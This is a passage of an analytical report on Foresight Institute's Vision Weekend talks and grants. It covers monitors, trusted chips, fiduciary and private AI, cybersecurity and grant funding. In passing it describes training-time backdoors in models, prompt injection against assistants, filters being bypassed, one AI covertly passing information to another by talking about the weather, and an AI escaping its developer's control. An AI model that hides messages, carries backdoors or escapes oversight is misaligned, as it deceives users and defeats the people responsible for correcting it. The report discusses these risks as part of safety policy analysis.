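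One reader objected that better monitors would mostly make AI more useful and AI companies richer. Hobbhahn agreed that monitors could make commercial AI more capable, but thought the effect would be small compared with the work of the hundreds of people already advancing frontier AI.

Hobbhahn's own company is a test of the idea. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and would sell tools for overseeing coding agents. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations, though the other two directors can outvote that person. Apollo also turned down some offers of investment, and having more offers than it accepted suggests that investors expect it to find customers. When Hobbhahn wrote the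 essay, he said that broad demand was still unproven.

### Chips that users can check

Suppose a clinic wants to run an AI model on patients' records in a rented data centre. Ordinary encryption protects the records on the way there, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and the data centre's owner could then read them.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a chip that is meant to prevent this. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program in the sealed area and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer put in the chip. The clinic checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects. If they match, it sends the records in a form that only this program can decrypt. Purely mathematical methods can give similar assurances with less trust in hardware, but they are slow. Flashbots, a research company that works on Ethereum,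 estimates in *Zero Trust Execution Environments* that computing on data while it stays encrypted takes 10,000 to a million times as long.

The arrangement depends on the people who make the chip. If someone at the factory kept a copy of the key, they could use an ordinary computer to forge the signature, and the clinic would unknowingly send its records to that computer. The clinic also has to assume that the chip contains no hidden circuit and that the service that certifies genuine chips doesn't certify fakes. Flashbots adds that the fastest server chips aren't designed to resist someone with physical access, so users still have to trust the data centre.

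Governments have the same problem. *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control* (Loohuis, 2026) describes European programmes worth more than €2 billion that still run on American processors, with components that nobody certifies.

Sudo's Project SOVereign aims to replace this trust with evidence. Foresight Institute's *Sudo ML* (2026) describes chips that are open and verifiable, so that users can confirm for themselves that a chip runs as intended. An open design lets outsiders search for back doors, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of proving that the chip in a user's hand matches the design. One possible check is to photograph finished chips under a microscope, but if users can check only a sample, they still have to trust that the rest are the same. Even the design work can take years. Halfacree reports in *The COSMIC Project Aims to Deliver a CHERI-Powered Open Source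 Secure Enclave* that the partners in this related British project, which has government backing, have given themselves three years, until 2028, to produce an open design for the sealed-off part alone.

Better chips wouldn't necessarily favour users, either. Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a demonstration in which the owner of a valuable model lends it to an untrusted borrower, who runs it on its own machines but can't access the weights. Here the same technology protects the AI from the person who has the computer, so a chip can serve Parikh's aim or Posner's, depending on who controls the keys.

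### An AI that owes its user loyalty

A fiduciary's duty to a client matters most when the two have conflicting interests. Suppose an investment adviser would earn $5,000 by recommending one fund and nothing by recommending a better one. An adviser with a fiduciary duty can't steer the client to the worse fund for the commission. Fiduciaries must also keep their clients' secrets and do competent work, and a client can sue a fiduciary who fails to do so.

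Two months after his Vision Weekend talk, Posner explained his version of fiduciary AI in the Trust Revolution podcast episode *Your Money, Your Data, Your Mind*. He likes the concept because it combines confidentiality with undivided loyalty, and in his view today's online AI services offer neither. He agreed with the host that a fiduciary AI would be bound "legally and technically". But a month earlier, in *Not Your Keys, Not Your Mind*, his co-founder Cason (2026) had told an audience in El Salvador that a fiduciary AI has no legal obligation at all, because its design makes betrayal impossible.

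Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that whether fiduciary duties apply to an AI depends partly on how its maker markets it and how users rely on it. A company that advertises undivided loyalty might therefore acquire the duties that Cason disclaims. This would probably be good for users, since encryption can keep their information secret without making the advice they get competent.

Both founders base their approach on Bitcoin. Anyone who knows the secret key to some bitcoins can spend them. People who leave their keys with an exchange depend on its honesty and solvency, and many have lost their money that way. Posner's company, Vora, wants people to hold their AI the way they can hold bitcoins, with the model and its memories on their own device under their own keys. The law firm Loeb & Loeb supports part of the case in *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026),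 where it expects that courts will demand, or companies will sell, the records of private thinking that people leave with AI services.

The comparison with bitcoin works well for access and privacy, since no company can read, alter or switch off an AI that runs entirely on the user's machine. It works badly for loyalty. A bitcoin does nothing by itself, and software can verify a signature instantly, but no such test exists for a model's intentions. A person who holds every key to a model could still have a disloyal AI if someone inserted a hidden back door during training. *Interpretability and Security of AI Models*, a Foresight seminar by Leonardis, covered such back doors, which users might be unable to detect.

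An honest model can also act against its owner if it reads a stranger's instructions and mistakes them for the user's. Posner proposes dividing the work between two AIs. A "Guardian" AI has access to the user's secrets but can't browse the web. When it needs an app, it starts a second AI that has internet access but no private data and can answer only by choosing from a fixed list of messages.

Posner says this makes the Guardian secure by design, which is plausible as long as no outside text ever reaches it. But people mostly want an assistant to handle things other people wrote, such as emails and contracts. Vora will have to either keep those away from the Guardian or accept some of the risk it set out to remove.

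### One model, a dissident and a criminal

Two hypothetical people, Mina and Karl, own identical devices with a capable AI that no outsider can inspect. Mina documents police violence under an authoritarian government, and Karl runs an extortion business.

For Mina, user control is a safety measure. If she used an online service, the police could order the company to hand over her notes and the names of her witnesses. They could also make it change the AI to give her bad advice. The Investor's Podcast's *OpenClaw and Self-Sovereign AI* (2026) discusses a programme that aims to equip activists with AI. User control would also benefit many people with no enemies, because a company that stores millions of intimate conversations attracts thieves.

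Everything that protects Mina also protects Karl. An online service might notice that he was drafting threats and close his account, but with a private model nobody else sees the drafts and the developer can't cut him off. If the AI itself starts to behave dangerously, only Karl could notice, and he may not care. Oversight by the user works when the user would bear the harm, but it doesn't protect other people from a user who is causing it.

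Posner replies that an AI can't teach anything that a person couldn't learn in a library, and nobody closes libraries because a reader might make a bomb. He accepts that the dangers are real but thinks it more dangerous if only governments and big companies control AI. The analogy was stronger when chatbots mainly answered questions. Agents can do work that a library can't, such as writing Karl's software for him or contacting a thousand victims overnight, and lack of skill and time is a large part of what holds criminals back.

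How much this matters depends on the crime. Extortion leaves evidence in payments and victims' inboxes, so the police can pursue Karl without reading his prompts, just as they could if he had kept his plans in his head. If he wanted to make a pathogen, investigating afterwards would be too late. The case for private AI is therefore good for models that can't help much with mass killing, but it weakens as models become more capable of helping. Developers can't recall a model once it is on users' devices, so someone has to judge how dangerous it is before release, which brings back the dispute over open-weight models.

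Trusted chips offer a partial solution. The most capable models could run in data centres, inside sealed hardware, with a filter that blocks a short list of requests about weapons of mass destruction and reports nothing else. If the filter's code were public, Mina could check that it didn't screen for political writing, and the chip could prove that it was running that code. A government could still order a longer list, but not in secret. Mina would still have to trust the chip's makers, and Gleave's results suggest that people would find ways past the filter. Karl could also still use any less capable model he already had.

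### Is defence falling behind?

Posner expects technology to make defence cheaper than attack, at least for people's homes. Another Vision Weekend speaker, Saturnin Pugnet, reportedly warned in Puerto Rico in February 2026 that defence is lagging behind offence. Pugnet is a technology investor and a founding member of the digital identity project Worldcoin. His exact claim and his reasons for it are uncertain, because Foresight Institute's *Saturnin Pugnet* gives only the talk's title, "Different AGI Scenarios".

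Events since then mostly support the warning about computer security. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of these break-ins probably involved AI.

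Defenders have the same tools and are finding flaws very quickly. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) puts the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before, so with twice as many flaws recorded, the number they exploit has roughly doubled.

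Maintainers are fixing software flaws more slowly than AI is finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a count of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found in other people's software. Maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4%, and another 4,866 were waiting. Because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, maintainers have to write and test a fix for every flaw and persuade users to install it.

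Still, the British agency said that the attacks it had seen were faster and cheaper versions of old ones, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Most of the lag is therefore in applying existing defences. The situation is less encouraging for AI models themselves, because newly trained attackers beat every defence tested in the Go experiments.

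## How the sessions connect to Foresight's AI safety grants

Foresight funds some of the work its speakers present. It launched its AI safety grants in August 2023, and by October it had received more than 50 applications and approved two, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023). Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö got $52,682 for Aintelope, a project on AI agents that model human emotions. Keenan Pepper, a software engineer who later spoke at Vision Weekend, got $70,000.

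The programme's plans have changed every year since then:

| Date | Planned budget per year | Size of grants | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | $52,682 and $70,000 (first two) | Neurotechnology, security, multi-agent AI |
| November 2024 | $1.5–2 million | – | The same three, plus automated research and forecasting |
| January–May 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 | The same four |
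| Mid-2026 | About $3 million | $10,000–100,000 | Seven areas, including longevity and nanotechnology |
| Call closing October 31, 2026 | – | $30,000–100,000 | Local computing, coordination and accountability, AI for science |

Actual spending in 2024 was $1.5 million, according to Foresight's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024). In November 2024, Foresight announced the range of $1.5–2 million in *New Funding Category Open in Foresight's AI Safety Grants* (2024), and two months later its *Request for Proposals* (2025) more than doubled it. The 2026 figure, on the programme page *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, is lower and has to cover more fields. Applicants in longevity and nanotechnology don't have to show that their work reduces the risks of AI, so the AI safety budget probably fell by more than the total.

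The programme's funders in 2026 are Protocol Labs (which develops decentralised data storage), the investment firms Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital, and private donors whom Foresight doesn't name. Foresight also gets money for its general costs, which isn't specifically for the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $175,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2025, and at least $769,000 from Tallinn and $51,000 from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz in 2026.

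### From application to award

Foresight's staff first check proposals for fit, then send the strong ones to technical advisors. In January 2025, Foresight promised each of these proposals at least three advisors and a 15-minute interview. By May, Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) no longer specified the number of advisors, and the interview had become optional. The criteria have changed less. Reviewers look for a reduction in existential risk, a capable team, concrete progress within one to three years, and ideas that may well fail but would matter a lot if they worked.

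The latest call, also titled *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, requires grantees to publish their code, data and results. Foresight takes about three months to review applications, so it will probably choose the winners around the end of January 2027.

Since the 2026 round, Foresight has run the grants through its AI Nodes, hubs in San Francisco and Berlin with offices, events and computers for private data. It has also started a community Node in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. People can apply to use the offices or computers for free without a grant, but Foresight strongly prefers to fund people who will work at a Node and rarely funds those who want only money. A grant therefore usually brings someone into the community that attends Vision Weekend. Foresight planned to hold the Saturday party of the November 2026 Vision Weekend at the San Francisco Node.

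### Which sessions match the grants

Three of the mid-2026 focus areas closely match the AI talks. "AI for Security" covers systems that find and repair flaws automatically, "Private AI" includes personal AI devices like Posner's, and "Decentralized & Cooperative AI" continues the ideas in *Gaming the Future*. Several people behind that book's ideas have received grants, including Mark Miller and Gernot Heiser, a leading developer of the seL4 kernel. Christian Schroeder de Witt, who worked on the experiment in which one AI passed inside information to another by talking about the weather, has also received one.

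Other talks don't clearly fit the grant programme. The 2025 rules exclude general alignment research, so a new method for making a single model honest would probably not qualify. Wayne's and Rish's talks, on more capable AI, don't fit either. Hobbhahn's safety products are a closer fit, but companies have to explain why they need a grant. Forecasting, by contrast, has been a focus area since 2024 but doesn't appear in the titles of the AI talks.

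The October 2026 call added a subject directly relevant to Hobbhahn's talk. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* asks whether insurance could give companies more reason to prevent harm to outsiders. An insurer would examine an AI company's security and incident record, and charge a careless company higher premiums every year, even if no disaster had happened.

Foresight accepts that the worst disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay. One idea it lists is liability for near misses. Suppose an AI escapes from a company's control and does no damage, but experts think that one such escape in a thousand would lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. No company could pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe, but a large company could afford to pay the expected harm of $1 billion for each escape, and a court could charge it that amount. Everyone would have to agree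 on the probability, which would be very hard. The scheme also gives companies a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would only work with outside inspectors.

### Neurotechnology as a safety measure

Neurotechnology has its own track at Vision Weekend, but Foresight treats it as a form of AI safety in its grants. One hope is that brain–computer interfaces could help people keep up with advanced AI. Another involves whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure in enough detail to run it as software. Foresight Institute's *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* suggests that if emulations arrived early enough, software minds with human values would already exist when other advanced AI appeared.

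This seems unlikely to happen in time. In a 2023 Foresight seminar, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording was still setting out what it would take to simulate the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Foresight responds in *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* that AI has opened up faster routes, which is true, but AI is also speeding up AI research.

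A "lo-fi" emulation would be quicker to make, because it is a neural network trained on recordings of a person's brain and behaviour and doesn't need a map of every connection. Foresight runs a $1 million prize for progress on these. But much of the safety case for an emulation is that it works like a human mind inside, and a network that imitates someone may not. It could behave just like that person in every test and then act very differently in a new situation. A faithful emulation would still carry a risk, because its owner could run a million copies of it, which is the kind of concentrated power that Foresight wants to avoid.

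Neurotechnology may still be worth some of the money, since few AI safety funders support it and the medical benefits could be large. (The workshop announcement gives $5 million a year for neurotechnology alone. This is almost certainly a mistake, as the 2025 rules give about that sum for all four areas together.)

### Grantees who speak and speakers who get grants

Foresight may invite someone it already funds, fund someone who has already spoken, or give out money at the event itself.

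Pepper is a clear case of a grantee who later spoke. Foresight had approved Pepper's $70,000 grant by October 2023, and Pepper gave the talk "Training Agents in Multi Agent Scenarios" in December 2024. The grant was for "Embedded Agency Playgrounds", virtual worlds in which an AI agent's own workings are part of the environment, so other agents may be able to read or interfere with them. Pepper's *Environments for Empirical Embedded Agency Research* highlights games that an agent can win only by revealing its internal state to its opponent.

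The project's main goal was to repeat the result of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which programs cooperate after proving things about each other. Pepper wanted to use trained neural networks in place of handwritten logic. If that worked, it would partly answer the objection that nobody can prove much about modern AI systems.

One of Foresight Institute's pages lists nine talks from that edition, not counting the introduction, and at least four were by people or organisations on the institute's lists of grantees. Grantees also gave showcases at that edition for holders of the expensive pass. The November 2026 programme listed 25 fellows and grantees separately from the main speakers.

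Posner, by contrast, seems to have spoken before receiving his grant. His talk was in December 2025, and Foresight Institute's *Vora Aegis* (2026) lists a 2026 grant under "Private AI" for "a provably secure and loyal AI guardian", without giving the amount or month. The first round of applications for the Nodes closed on December 31, according to Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, so he could have applied before the talk, just after it or months later.

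ML Sudo's case is less clear. Foresight Institute's *Project Sovereign* (2026) records a grant in the same year as Sudo's Puerto Rico talk, but again gives no month. Foresight was advertising Sudo as a speaker before December 9, 2025, and listed a different employer, Electric Coin Company. The invitation therefore probably came before the grant, but the talk may have come after it.

Speakers at Vision Weekend could get grants more often than other applicants even if speaking didn't help them. Suppose 100 researchers apply, and Foresight's staff already know and admire 20 of them. The staff invite ten of the 20 to speak. Later they fund half of the 20 and a tenth of the other 80, without considering who gave a talk. Five of the ten speakers get grants, compared with 13 of the 90 other applicants, so the speakers' success rate is more than three times as high.

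Something like this is quite likely, because the field is small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round also recommended money for Apollo Research and for Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, so the same people meet in many places. Better evidence would be a reviewer's report of first hearing about a project at Vision Weekend, or the success rate of similar applicants who had not spoken there.

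The $10,000 contests are the event's only direct route to funding. Foresight Institute announced a grant of that size in London and another in San Francisco in November 2026, but neither event's page lists a winner. The November prize was open to any frontier technology, so it may have gone to a project unrelated to AI.

Foresight's workshops are more closely connected to the grants. According to Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop*, projects that begin at the Berlin workshop can apply for Foresight funding, and the participants, who included Posner and Sudo in July 2026, vote on a $10,000 prize.

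### Training researchers and trying neglected ideas

Two talks in December 2024 were about how to build the field. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors and has received funding from Foresight. Kidd's *Accelerating AI Safety Researchers @ Vision Weekend US 2024* has no published summary, but a hypothetical example shows the general case for training. If it costs $50,000 to train one person, and half of the trainees spend ten years in AI safety, then $100,000 spent on training leads to ten years of research, while the same amount spent on a salary might pay for one.

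This calculation is too generous, because some trainees would have entered the field anyway and other funders have to pay their salaries afterwards. Some trainees may also take jobs making AI more capable. Training still looks like a good use of money if at least a fifth of those ten years would not have happened without it.

Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio, a software company with an AI safety team, spoke on "Neglected Approaches to AI Safety". Foresight lists AE Studio among past grantees in *Safe Multi-Agent Scenarios*, apparently because Pepper's project was based there. The talk's title is close to the programme's reasoning, since Foresight has called its focus areas "underexplored" from the start. Neglected ideas can be worth funding because a first attempt usually teaches more than a hundredth. But researchers also neglect bad ideas, so a funder looking for neglected ideas will receive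 plenty of bad ones. Foresight's original call sensibly addressed this by inviting applicants to investigate why an area might not deserve funding.

### Sponsors with a stake in the subject

Sponsors of the November 2026 edition could get a ticket, publicity and access to private events for $10,000. The $15,000 package included a presentation, and sponsors who paid $25,000 could help create a track. Influence over the programme was fairly cheap, since $25,000 is less than the smallest typical grant in the October call.

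Vitalik Buterin backed the Cypherpunk track at Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico*. Through Ethereum, he has an intellectual stake in decentralised technology, and very probably a financial one. Apollo Research had a more direct interest in the London programme. It supported the AI track, and was starting to sell safety products when its founder gave a talk on why they can be good business. Neither event page gives the terms of the support, so it is unclear whether either sponsor chose any speakers.

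Hobbhahn's argument could still be right, and he was an obvious person to invite even without the connection. But the audience should have known about it, and should seek the opinion of someone without a product to sell before accepting that the market is large.

### One organisation chooses both

Foresight chooses the speakers and the grantees, and gives many of the grantees offices. This could make an idea Foresight likes seem more popular than it is. Someone who hears five speakers praise private AI may think their opinions are independent, even though Foresight chose all five and funds some of them. Grantees may also be reluctant to criticise their funder in public.

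Outside advisors reduce this risk, and applicants have to declare their connections to Foresight, but the published rules don't cover what happens after an applicant declares one. This matters in Miller's case because he is a past grantee, a speaker and, according to the institute's podcast notes for *What's at Stake in the Game?*, a senior fellow of the institute.

Speakers have shown some disagreement on stage. The 2023 panel in France argued over whether developers should release powerful models, and Naam has doubted the fast takeoff that Foresight's own leaders once thought likely. The November 2026 list included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, but this is weaker evidence of disagreement, since people from different organisations may agree. The sharpest disagreement, between Yudkowsky and Miller, was on Foresight's podcast.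 Foresight has also given grants to people outside its usual allies, such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

Published results would best address doubts about favouritism. Grantees must send Foresight regular progress reports, but the public entries for Posner and Sudo describe only their plans. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds similar work, gives more detail. For example, its list of grants shows that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $134,175 in 2023–2024 for a contest on cooperation between AI systems, and it links some grants to their outputs.

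Even with such a list, it would be hard to tell what Foresight's money had achieved. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for Schroeder de Witt to join a research group at Oxford, and Foresight has also funded him, so both could reasonably claim some credit for what he discovers.
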